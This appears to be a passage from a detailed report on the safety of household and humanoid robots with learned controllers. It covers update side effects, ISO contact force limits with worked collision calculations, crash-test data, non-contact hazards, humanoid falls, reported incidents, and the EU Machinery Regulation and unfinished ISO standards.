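| π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| Tang and colleagues' reasoning model | 74.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

The reasoning model is worse at the original tasks but far better at new ones. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees rather than what it should do, it lost 12.2 points, about as much as π0.5, which lost 11.2. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real robot it had never controlled before, whereas the untrained model succeeded in none.

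The strongest general models do better still. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra scored above 95 per cent on the LIBERO family, including LIBERO-PRO, when it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On real robots, without demonstrations, it picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a system using Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve real tasks, compared with 30 for π0.5.

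So the brittleness seen in 2025 no longer applies to all learned robots. A manufacturer with a short list of tasks can be more confident than before that its robot will perform them in an unfamiliar room. But these tests measure completed tasks, not injuries. A robot that fails four times in 108 and does ten jobs a day will fail every two or three days, and the danger depends greatly on whether it stands still or drops a kettle.

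The improvement also makes it harder to know the robot's tasks before it is sold. A model that repeats its trained tasks whatever the instruction has, in effect, a fixed list of tasks, but one that can follow new requests can do things its manufacturer never tested. It will probably do many of them well enough that owners keep asking.

### Changes after the sale

A manufacturer may update the controller to correct a fault, or train a shared model on recordings from all its robots. A robot may also adapt to its own household, for instance by learning where Mrs Ito keeps her cups. Any of these changes can make the original assessment out of date.

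With conventional software, engineers can often see which parts of a program depend on the line they changed. With a neural network, a correction for one situation alters numbers that the network also uses in others. Suppose a very small network sets the tray robot's speed, in metres a second, as

speed = 0.3 × brightness + 0.3 × width

where both inputs run from 0 to 1. In a bright, wide lobby, the speed is 0.6. In a bright, narrow corridor, where the width counts as 0, it is 0.3. Staff complain that the robot is too slow in the lobby, so the developers train it to go at 0.8 there. The smallest adjustment to the two numbers that does this raises both to 0.4. The robot now also drives through the corridor at 0.4, a third faster than before, although nobody asked for that and no corridor appeared in the new training data.

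The same thing happens in a large network. If developers take a small training step of size η to reduce the error *L* in situation *a*, the network's output *f* in another situation *b* changes by about

−η ∇*f*(*b*) · ∇*L*(*a*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of how strongly each of the network's numbers affects a quantity. The product is zero only if none of the network's numbers affects both quantities, or if the effects cancel out. Developers don't want it to be zero everywhere, because these shared numbers let a robot learn about all corridors from a few. But developers can't easily tell in advance what else a change will affect.

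*HazardArena* (2026) gives an example from a real robot arm. After researchers trained π0 only on safe tasks, it also completed 39.6 per cent of trials of closely matched dangerous ones. It had learned to hand objects over, and did so even when it was dangerous. When the researchers added examples of refusal to the training, dangerous completions fell to 0.4 per cent, and average success on the safe tasks stayed about the same. Success on individual safe tasks changed more. It rose from 37 to 55 per cent on one and fell from 42 to 35 per cent on another, though the fall could be chance.

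Robot training does not always have serious side effects. Tang and colleagues compared their model before and after robot training on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision. The average change was 0.15 points, and no single change was clearly different from zero. This is good evidence that a model can learn a new skill without forgetting its old ones. It is weaker evidence about safety at home, because a model could do as well on these tests as before and still become slightly more likely to pick up a knife when it shouldn't.

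A robot's behaviour can even change while its network stays the same. In simulated tests with a humanoid, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent after it studied demonstrations and wrote itself notes, with no change to the network. If a household robot kept such notes, an inspector who only compared its network with the certified version would miss any change in behaviour they caused.

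A robot that learns from a whole fleet could learn from accidents it is unlikely to have itself. If an accident happens once in a hundred years of use, a thousand robots will have about ten a year. But a bad lesson would also reach every robot. Eide and Holt would therefore let a robot with a fixed controller reach the second-highest level of autonomy, and would limit one that learns from a fleet to supervised work unless each site approves the updates.

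### Reassessing only what changed

Repeating the whole assessment after every update would be expensive, particularly since a new network also restarts the count of failure-free hours. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes measuring how far a robot has moved from its certified condition, which it defines as a region *B* of acceptable states. The measure is the distance from the robot's present state, *S*(*t*), to the nearest point in *B*, so it is zero while the robot stays inside *B*. If the distance exceeds an agreed margin, the robot loses some of its permissions or undergoes a new assessment.

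For controllers that change regularly, the manufacturer would agree on a range of permitted changes beforehand, under a scheme similar to the American regulator's for medical devices. Eide and Holt also want to monitor the robot's surroundings. If a baby arrives in the household, even an unchanged robot may need a new assessment. If a confirmed failure leads to recertification, the new tests must include the situation in which it occurred.

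The weak point is that nobody can observe the distance directly, as Eide and Holt acknowledge. A monitoring system would have to rely on substitutes such as task statistics and sensor logs. In the speed example, a manufacturer that monitored the robot only in the lobby would see the change it had planned and miss the faster driving in the corridor. To choose the right measurements, the manufacturer would have to know which behaviour might change, but the reassessment is meant to find that out.

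The proposal makes more sense for a robot built from separate parts. If an update changes only the speech software, and engineers can show that this software cannot affect the brake, they don't need to test the brake again. For a single network that does everything, there may be no smaller part to reassess. The proposal also requires good records, but in the German project, where specialists watched three robots closely for three years, nobody systematically recorded the exact software versions.

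### Is a reasonable process enough?

Defenders of the existing standards can reply that ISO never promised a complete list of hazards, and that knife manufacturers don't list everything people might cut. ISO 13482 requires only a search for hazards. Industrial robot standards have moved in the same direction. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 replaces the chapter on identifying hazards with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that even newer methods of hazard analysis cannot guarantee completeness.

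This reading of the standards is right, but the comparison with knives leaves out that the person holding the knife decides what to do with it. ISO also requires the manufacturer to evaluate the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place and prove that it is acceptable. To do that, the manufacturer needs some idea of how much its list has missed. It can get this for the tray robot from years of experience with similar machines. But if a robot takes any request, the manufacturer may hold a careful and reasonable workshop before the sale and still learn very little about the remaining risk.

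Reports from customers' homes could largely settle whether a robot's hazards can be listed. Suppose a manufacturer collects 1,000 near misses and sorts them by kind. A method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of near misses. If 60 kinds have occurred only once, that chance is about 6 per cent. If it falls to half a per cent after two years, the manufacturer can list the hazards, though later than the standards assumed. If it stays at 6 per cent because owners keep inventing new tasks, any list will remain incomplete.

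The manufacturer would also need to know how serious the new kinds are, because one new way to start a fire matters more than many new ways to spill tea. For updates, it could count the harmful side effects that its tests find before release and those that customers find afterwards. If customers rarely find any, reassessing only what changed is probably good enough.

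## Do force limits and a stop function still prevent harm?

A manufacturer that cannot foresee everything an owner will ask its robot to do can still limit the robot's speed and force, and make it stop when somebody comes too close. But these measures rely on two of the assumptions behind ISO 13482: that limits on speed and force keep harm within bounds, and that the robot can stop safely.

### How researchers measured the limits

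The main reference for contact limits is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO carried its limits over unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The limits are meant to prevent pain, which usually starts well before injury.

Some of the force limits come from tests on 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz. According to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, the researchers pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on each person's body, three times per point, and raised the force almost steadily. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as the moment when a growing sense of pressure first turns into pain.

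These tests produced pressure limits for cases in which a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps someone. The force limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. Experts estimated them from older literature, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls them preliminary. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) describes newer studies at Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, that exposed over 100 people to pendulum blows and pinching. ISO cannot simply adopt the new limits, because the instruments that measure a robot's blows imitate the stiffness of the human body, and those stiffness values also came from the literature. Combining the new limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results.

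ISO allows twice as much force in contacts that last less than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes a case where the limit is 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that. According to slides from Fraunhofer IFF (2019), the specification allows no impacts to the head or neck.

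### One collision, worked through

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists ISO's values for twelve body regions. The effective mass is how much of the body's mass takes part in the collision. For the lower leg, it is the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg away. The last column is calculated for a robot arm with 8 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load. ISO estimates a robot arm's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole load, which gives 6 kilograms.

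| Body region | Force limit, lasting contact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed of the arm, brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | No impact allowed |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.78 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.96 m/s |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg | 1.22 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.38 m/s |
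| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.45 m/s |

The calculation treats the body's tissue as a spring between two masses, *m*ᵣ for the robot and *m*ₕ for the person. When the arm hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. The spring has then absorbed the energy ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed at impact and 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ. A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* holds *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

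*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

For the chest, *μ* is 5.2 kilograms, *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre and *F* is 280 newtons, so the arm may move at up to 0.78 metres a second. At half a metre a second, the force peaks at about 180 newtons and the chest compresses by about 7 millimetres. Zanella and colleagues point out that whether the arm then bounces off doesn't affect the peak force, which has already occurred.

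A hand can tolerate being hit by a fairly fast robot arm because the hand is light and gets pushed aside. If the hand is flat on a table, it cannot move and absorbs all the arm's energy. Applying the limit for lasting contact lowers the permitted speed from 1.38 to 0.21 metres a second. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculated 0.13 and 0.16 metres a second for two real robot arms in this situation.

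Heavy mobile robots do much worse. If the hard casing of the 150-kilogram home robot in ISO's application guide hit someone's lower leg at 1 metre a second, the force would be about 1,700 newtons by the same formula, nearly seven times the limit for a brief impact. The robot would have to slow to 0.15 metres a second to stay within the limit. Foam that compresses by 5 centimetres under the permitted force would raise the permitted speed to about 0.53 metres a second. A robot like this needs padding and a protective stop, because relying on a pain limit alone would make it too slow to be useful.

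The safe speed also depends on what the robot is holding. Zanella and colleagues explain that the force limits assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, and that the permitted speed is proportional to the area. By this rule, the arm in the table could move a skewer with a tip of one square millimetre towards someone's chest at only 8 millimetres a second. The manufacturer of a robot with a fixed gripper can measure its contact area once, but if a learned controller lets the robot pick up whatever is in a kitchen drawer, the contact area and the safe speed can change with each object.

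### Children and older people

ISO conceded in 2014 that it had no complete injury data for ISO 13482, and the gap is still large. The Mainz study tested healthy adults, and Behrens and Zimmermann used data from working-age people because that group is the most likely to work beside industrial robots.

Crash tests have filled some of the remaining gaps. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into two dummies, one representing a child aged three to five and the other an average man. The robot weighed 60 kilograms alone and 133 kilograms with a dummy passenger. They measured blows to the child dummy's head with the head injury criterion (HIC), which the Tokyo laboratory had also used, and estimated how likely the man's shin was to break.

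| Speed at impact | HIC, child's head | Chance of a broken shin, man |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 33.2% |

At the highest speed, the child also had a 32 per cent chance of a serious chest injury from the lighter robot and 51 per cent from the heavier one. At the two lower speeds, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest. These results are good evidence for speed limits, but they also show why a robot's own speed is not enough to judge the risk, since the tray robot and someone walking towards it can collide at 2.4 metres a second.

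Slow collisions were more harmful to the man's leg, and the risk is higher still for older people. Paez-Granados and Billard cite research that puts the fracture risk for people over 70 at 1.68 times higher for men and 1.89 times higher for women. If these factors apply at 1 metre a second, their risk is roughly 13 to 15 per cent. The figures come from one robot and two dummies, and soft covers would lower them considerably. In a simulation, a rubber surface reduced peak head acceleration by up to 82 per cent.

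Force limits can still work when the exact thresholds are uncertain. In the spring model, force is proportional to speed, so if a frail person tolerates only half as much force, the manufacturer can halve the speed. Falls are harder to deal with because, in the dummy tests, the danger from hitting the ground did not depend on how fast the robot had been going. Falls after a collision would have caused a serious head injury in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy and one of three with the adult dummy. A dummy cannot catch its balance as a person might, so the tests do not show how often a gentle bump would knock someone over. But even a painless bump could make a resident with a walking frame fall and break a hip.

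### A hot bath, the wrong pills and a pan on the stove

Force limits don't prevent harm that a robot causes without touching anyone. Suppose Mrs Ito asks a robot with an arm to run her a nice hot bath. The robot turns the tap all the way to hot, waits until the tub is full and calls her. Diabetes has dulled the feeling in her feet, so she steps in before she notices that the water is 60°C. Water that hot can cause a deep burn in about five seconds, and older people's skin burns faster.

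| Protective measure | What it responds to | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | A fast arm | Nothing, because the arm turns the tap slowly |
| Force limit | A hard push | Nothing, because the tap needs about 10 newtons |
| Protective stop | A person close by | Nothing while Mrs Ito is in her bedroom. When she comes in, the robot stops, but the water stays hot |
| Boundary on the map | The robot in a forbidden room | Nothing, because running baths is one of its jobs |
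| Self-tests | A broken part | Nothing, because every part works |
| Emergency stop button | A person who presses it | Nobody sees a reason to press it until she is burned |
| Warning in the manual | A person who remembers it | Mrs Ito has never seen the manual |

The protective stop would not have helped her even at the highest performance level, because a more reliable stop function only makes it more certain that the robot will stand still beside the bath.

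The same measures would not stop the robot from giving Mrs Ito the wrong pills. It could carry them slowly, wait until she was ready and put them gently in her hand. If it handed things over more smoothly, she would also be more likely to receive the wrong pills.

The stop function can add to the danger when a robot is cooking. Suppose the robot is frying something in half a litre of oil at 180 degrees when a visiting child runs into the kitchen. The scanner detects the child and the robot stops as it should, which puts the robot itself in a safe state. But if the burner keeps putting one kilowatt into the oil, the oil warms by about one degree a second. It can catch fire by itself at around 360 degrees, so a fire could start about three minutes after the robot stops.

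Engineers can prevent all of these accidents with conventional devices. A mixing valve can cap the water temperature, a locked dispenser can release only the dose that is due, and a stove can switch itself off when the robot stops. The robot could carry a thermometer and be programmed not to call anyone to a bath above 40 degrees. ISO 13482 requires the manufacturer to deal with each hazard it identifies, so a manufacturer that listed hot water as a hazard would find it hard to defend leaving out such a device.

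This partly supports the first view. A force limit covers even collisions that nobody foresaw, but dangers that don't involve contact with the robot each need their own safeguard, such as a thermometer for hot water. The manufacturer therefore needs a complete list of those dangers, which is hard to write for an open-ended robot. If the list misses one, only the robot's own judgement can protect Mrs Ito, which is why supporters of the third view want to test for semantic safety.

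### When stopping means falling

A wheeled robot that loses power rolls to a halt or brakes. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

A rough estimate shows how serious this is. Suppose a humanoid weighs 65 kilograms, is 1.7 metres tall and tips over like a straight pole. Its centre of gravity starts 0.85 metres above the floor, so the fall releases

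*E* = *mgh* = 65 × 9.8 × 0.85 ≈ 540 joules

Walking at 1 metre a second, the same robot has about 33 joules of kinetic energy. In the collision example, the chest could absorb only 1.6 joules before the force passed the limit. The top of a falling pole of height *L* hits the floor at √(3*gL*), which is 7.1 metres a second for this robot, more than twice the highest speed in the crash tests. A real humanoid would bend at the joints, and a person underneath would take only part of the energy. But making the robot walk more slowly would hardly help, since almost all the energy in a fall comes from its weight and height.

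Bystanders also have little time to get out of the way. If the robot is leaning five degrees when its power fails, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. An old man who moves at half a metre a second would get 60 centimetres away in that time.

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (2025), Prather, a director at the American standards body ASTM International, calls stability the top safety concern for humanoids and says that no current standard fully addresses the risks of robots that balance. ISO has since been working on a standard for self-balancing industrial robots.

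Engineers have several substitutes for cutting the power. The robot can freeze its arms and stop walking while its legs keep balancing. If it cannot stay up for long, it can make a controlled descent:

1. It takes a step, if necessary, to get both feet under its weight.
2. It bends its knees and hips, using the motors as brakes, until it is kneeling or sitting.
3. It cuts the power only when it can no longer topple far.

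If the descent lowers the centre of gravity to 30 centimetres, about 190 joules remain, roughly a third of the original energy. The robot could also turn so that it falls away from people, if it can detect where they are.

A controlled descent needs a battery, leg motors, balance sensors and software that all still work after something has gone wrong. A conventional protective stop needs much less, and engineers can design it so that a broken wire or an empty battery also stops the machine. Most of a humanoid therefore becomes part of the safety function, including balance software that may be a learned controller. The manufacturer would then need the kind of proof that the second view requires, even if it had chosen containment for everything else.

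Simpler remedies change how the robot is built. A humanoid torso on a wide, wheeled base will not fall over when the power fails. Airbags or thick padding would soften the impact. Making the robot smaller helps most. A humanoid with the same proportions but half the height would weigh an eighth as much and fall half as far, which cuts the energy to a sixteenth, or 34 joules. Keeping people out of reach is less practical at home, because a circle with a radius of 1.7 metres covers 9 square metres, more than half of a living room that measures four metres by four.

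Robots that support people raise a similar problem. Suppose a robot has lifted Mrs Ito, who weighs 50 kilograms, 30 centimetres out of her armchair when a sensor fails. If its arms go limp, she drops with about 150 joules of energy. If they lock, she is stuck half standing, with tired legs and no one else in the room. Spring brakes that close when the power fails can hold her. A damper could then lower her slowly, but lowering her is right only if the chair is still behind her.

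ISO's application guide allows alternatives to a protective stop, and the manufacturer of a machine with one job can choose the best one in advance. A general-purpose robot may be holding a person, a pan of hot oil or nothing when a fault occurs. It would have to detect which before it could select a safe way to stop.

### Reported accidents

Accident reports could show which of these dangers matter most, but few establish a cause. Japan AISI pairs several press reports with kinds of risk to illustrate what can go wrong, but it did not investigate the accidents. One example is an ordinary mishap in which a tool slipped off a moulding machine during work with an air-powered robot and damaged the mould.

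The death at the South Korean distribution centre in 2023 is the most serious case. The robot reportedly mistook the man for a box, but Japan AISI does not say whether the error came from trained software or from a simple sensor that could not tell the two apart. Factories normally keep industrial robots like this one from moving while a person is within reach, so the accident may show a failure of conventional safeguards as much as one of recognition.

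The guide also lists a humanoid that fell over at its launch event and another that suddenly flailed its arms and injured a worker in China. It pairs the fall with the risk that AI behaves unexpectedly in situations it wasn't trained for, and the flailing with failed sensors and faulty emergency stops. These pairings are plausible guesses, but a fall can equally come from a weak motor, and flailing from a bad command. The guide relies on the operator's account of the delivery robot collision in Austin.

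The most detailed allegations about a humanoid come from a lawsuit against the American company Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him days after he warned its executives about the dangers of its humanoids.

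Gruendel ran impact tests with a model called F.02. The complaint alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, as Landymore reported in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door, and that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. They had not gone to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

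If the test results are accurate, they support force limits, because the robot tested had none strict enough. In the spring model, a robot that hits twenty times too hard would have to move at a twentieth of the speed to meet the limit. Outsiders may find the tests hard to repeat. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced that the company was retiring the model because maintaining it no longer made sense, and that it had melted robots down at a Finnish foundry to protect its proprietary hardware.

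The lawsuit also illustrates how little anyone records about incidents. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, says the suit alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses. Public databases do not fill this gap. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes an entry titled *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), with an AI-generated summary. Counting such entries as accidents would mean counting untested allegations.

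Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these reports either, because the hours of use are missing. Figure said in September 2026 that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes they had not trained in, but that count does not cover injuries or near misses. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that the company has published few deployment numbers and that nobody has independently tested its home demonstrations. Newspapers rarely report minor injuries, while a spectacular fall by a humanoid may be reported around the world even if it hurts no one.

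Good logs would at least let an investigator distinguish learned behaviour from conventional faults by comparing the movement the controller commanded with the movement the arm made. If the two match, the controller made a bad decision, and the investigator would then ask why no limit blocked it. If they differ, a motor, a sensor or the electronics probably failed. For the punched refrigerator, this comparison would show whether Figure needed to improve the robot's training or its hardware, but the public accounts describe the incident only as a malfunction.

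## What law and the unfinished standards require of home robots now

European law will soon require some of these records. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Its rules on learned behaviour mostly follow the first view, containment, because they require manufacturers to keep a machine within set limits. They follow the second view where learned software performs a safety function, because an outside body must assess that software. They take very little from the third view and don't require manufacturers to test a robot's everyday judgement.

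Manufacturers will probably have to meet the regulation before they can use the standards that should explain how to meet it. Some manufacturers are already taking orders from households.

### Humanoids sold, ordered and forecast

Manufacturers sold about 7,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026). Most went to institutions and companies that use them to develop AI models. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 shipments for 2024 and a forecast of around 82,000 for 2026, almost twelve times the 2025 sales. The forecast is much weaker evidence than the sales count.

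The Chinese manufacturer UBTech launched its U1 humanoids on 30 June 2026 and had more than 13,000 pre-orders about a week later, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). That is nearly twice as many humanoids as all manufacturers sold in 2025, but customers can cancel pre-orders, and deliveries were not due to start until September. The half-body model costs 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) and the full-body model 169,800 yuan. UBTech markets them to households and individuals for "emotional companionship" rather than housework. In November 2026, Rachman and colleagues still described humanoids that tidy a home as prototypes.

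Some companies plan to have people help robots with tasks the robots cannot yet do alone. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid Neo in October 2025, it said its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

### A defined task

The Machinery Regulation requires the same steps as ISO 12100. Several further requirements matter for learned robots:

- The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.
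- The control system must not let a self-evolving machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while it is learning.
- People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe.
- A self-evolving machine must be able to record how its safety software makes decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

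A movement space is easy to define, for instance with a boundary on the robot's map, but a task is much harder. If the manufacturer defines it as "household chores on request", the requirement rules out almost nothing. If the manufacturer lists ten chores, the control system has to prevent the robot from doing anything else. The regulation does not specify how narrow a task must be. It also defines machinery as parts joined together "for a specific application", so European law relies as much as ISO 13482 does on the standard's first assumption, that the robot's tasks are known.

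Sales literature also must not contradict the instructions on health and safety, so a manufacturer cannot list ten chores in the manual and then advertise a robot that does whatever its owner asks.

The duty to keep records concerns the decisions of safety software. An accident investigator might learn from those records whether a robot detected a person, but not necessarily why a learned controller swung an arm at a refrigerator.

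The regulation comes closest to the third view in requiring a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is going to do and why. This would help Mrs Ito if she were using the robot, but it would do less for a visiting child, because the regulation's definition of an operator covers people who run, clean, repair or move the machine, but not people who are only near it.

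The regulation also requires that a machine be stable enough not to fall over and that a power failure not create a hazard, but a walking humanoid needs power to stay upright. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A company could argue that its humanoid falls as safely as any walking robot can, but an authority might reply that a robot with a wheeled base would not fall.

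### Remote helpers

The regulation distinguishes between a supervisor and a driver, either of whom might help a robot from a distance. A supervisor watches a robot that works by itself and may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. A driver is responsible for the machine's movement and may guide it by remote control. Someone who steers a humanoid through folding a shirt seems closer to a driver.

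A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or no valid signal arrives within a set time. This rule suits a robot on wheels better than one carrying a pan of hot oil down a staircase. An autonomous robot must perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders, so its manufacturer cannot rely on a remote supervisor to notice a child near the robot.

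### When an outside body has to assess the robot

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own design and applies the CE marking, which indicates that the machine meets European law. Six categories require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national government for this work. Two of the six concern safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers safety systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system.

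The design of the robot therefore determines how much an outsider examines. The table assumes that learned safety software counts as self-evolving.

| How the robot protects people | What a notified body must assess |
|---|---|
| A conventional scanner stops it, and a learned controller does the chores | Nothing in the learned controller |
| A learned person detector stops it | The detector, but not the controller |
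| A learned program blocks dangerous requests | Probably that program, if its purpose is protection |

These rules make containment the cheapest option. A manufacturer that uses a conventional scanner avoids an outside assessment of its learned software, even if the controller often makes bad decisions. Adding a neural network that stops the robot from handing over the wrong pills makes the robot safer, but the network may then be a safety function that needs a certificate. A company could be tempted to leave out such a check or describe it as a convenience. But outside assessment could also bring tests of judgement into European law, because a notified body could hardly approve this network without testing what it blocks.

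The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, reports considerable debate about the term among AI practitioners and lawyers. It could cover only software that keeps learning after the sale, or also networks whose training ended in the factory. The regulation's references to an "intended evolution" and a "learning phase" fit the narrower reading better. But that reading would exempt most of today's person detectors, even though a network can miss someone whether or not it is still learning. A manufacturer that relies on the narrower reading may also have to withdraw its robots if the authorities disagree.

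### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

Manufacturers may choose how to show they meet the law, but following a harmonised standard is usually the easiest way. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write one, and the organisation can adopt an ISO text. The Commission then assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, a robot that follows the standard is presumed to meet the law, but only the legal requirements that the standard covers.

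That last condition limits what a standard can do for a robot whose behaviour is learned. If the standard covers braking but barely covers wrong decisions, the presumption of conformity will help mainly with braking. Following a harmonised standard also does not exempt a self-evolving safety function from outside assessment.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August note from a French body that works on occupational risks, says that no harmonised standards on AI were available yet under the regulation. The legal requirements apply even without these standards, so a manufacturer has to argue that its robot meets each requirement, with less certainty that an authority will accept the argument.

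### What counts as a substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
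4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

The last condition assumes that danger comes from moving parts, as the examples show.

| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer sends out an update it planned before the sale | No, because the manufacturer planned it |
| A contractor doubles a care home robot's speed, so it needs a new scanner wired into the stop function | Yes, and the contractor takes on the manufacturer's duties |
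| A contractor installs software that lets the robot sort pills | Probably not, because the new danger calls for neither guards nor stability measures |
| An owner doubles the speed of her own robot and adds a scanner | Yes, but private users do not take on the manufacturer's duties |

The result in the pills case seems backwards, since the definition does not cover the change even though a mix-up could kill someone. The contractor might still have duties under other laws. The manufacturer's planned update shows that the regulation relaxes the sixth assumption, that a machine stays unchanged. Changes are allowed if the manufacturer planned for them and kept them safe. But a manufacturer can plan to release a new network every month without knowing what each one will do.

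### The AI Act after July 2026

The European Union originally intended its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation, so a company might have needed two assessments for the same person detector. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so only a few of the Act's provisions apply to machines directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

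The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on training data, human oversight, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. A humanoid that goes on sale in February 2027 will precede the deadline by about a year and a half. The Machinery Regulation already requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities if it finds that its robot breaks the rules and endangers people, but this duty is narrower than monitoring every robot for problems.

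The 2026 law also narrowed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. Its explanatory text excludes AI systems that serve only purposes such as convenience or automation, so a learned controller that clears the table could be excluded. But the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the exemption as covering functions whose failure poses no risk to health or safety, and a controller that drops a kettle does pose such a risk. Until the Commission writes the new requirements, manufacturers cannot be sure whether those requirements will apply to the software that makes most of a robot's decisions.

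### Four unfinished standards

*Robots humanoïdes*, a news summary published by Le Fil Robotique on 21 September 2026, reported that a guide for French industry had reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and found that none had been published. ISO texts normally go from working draft to committee draft, then to a draft for public comment and a final draft. The second edition of ISO 13482 is the furthest along. It has been registered for final approval since 24 July 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, but Le Fil Robotique still listed it as unpublished fourteen months later.

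Three newer projects could also affect humanoids. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes ISO 25785-1, which covers robots that may fall over without power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes ISO 25874, a general standard for both service and industrial robots. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets* describes ISO 26264-1, which covers the data that developers use to train and test humanoids.

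| Standard | Latest listed stage | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, second edition | Final draft | Service robots in personal and professional use | Industrial and medical robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Homes and other non-industrial places |
| ISO 25874 | Second working draft | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Robots that ISO 13482 or ISO 10218 covers |
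| ISO 26264-1 | Working draft | Quality, security and privacy of data, from planning to disposal | Requirements for the robot itself |

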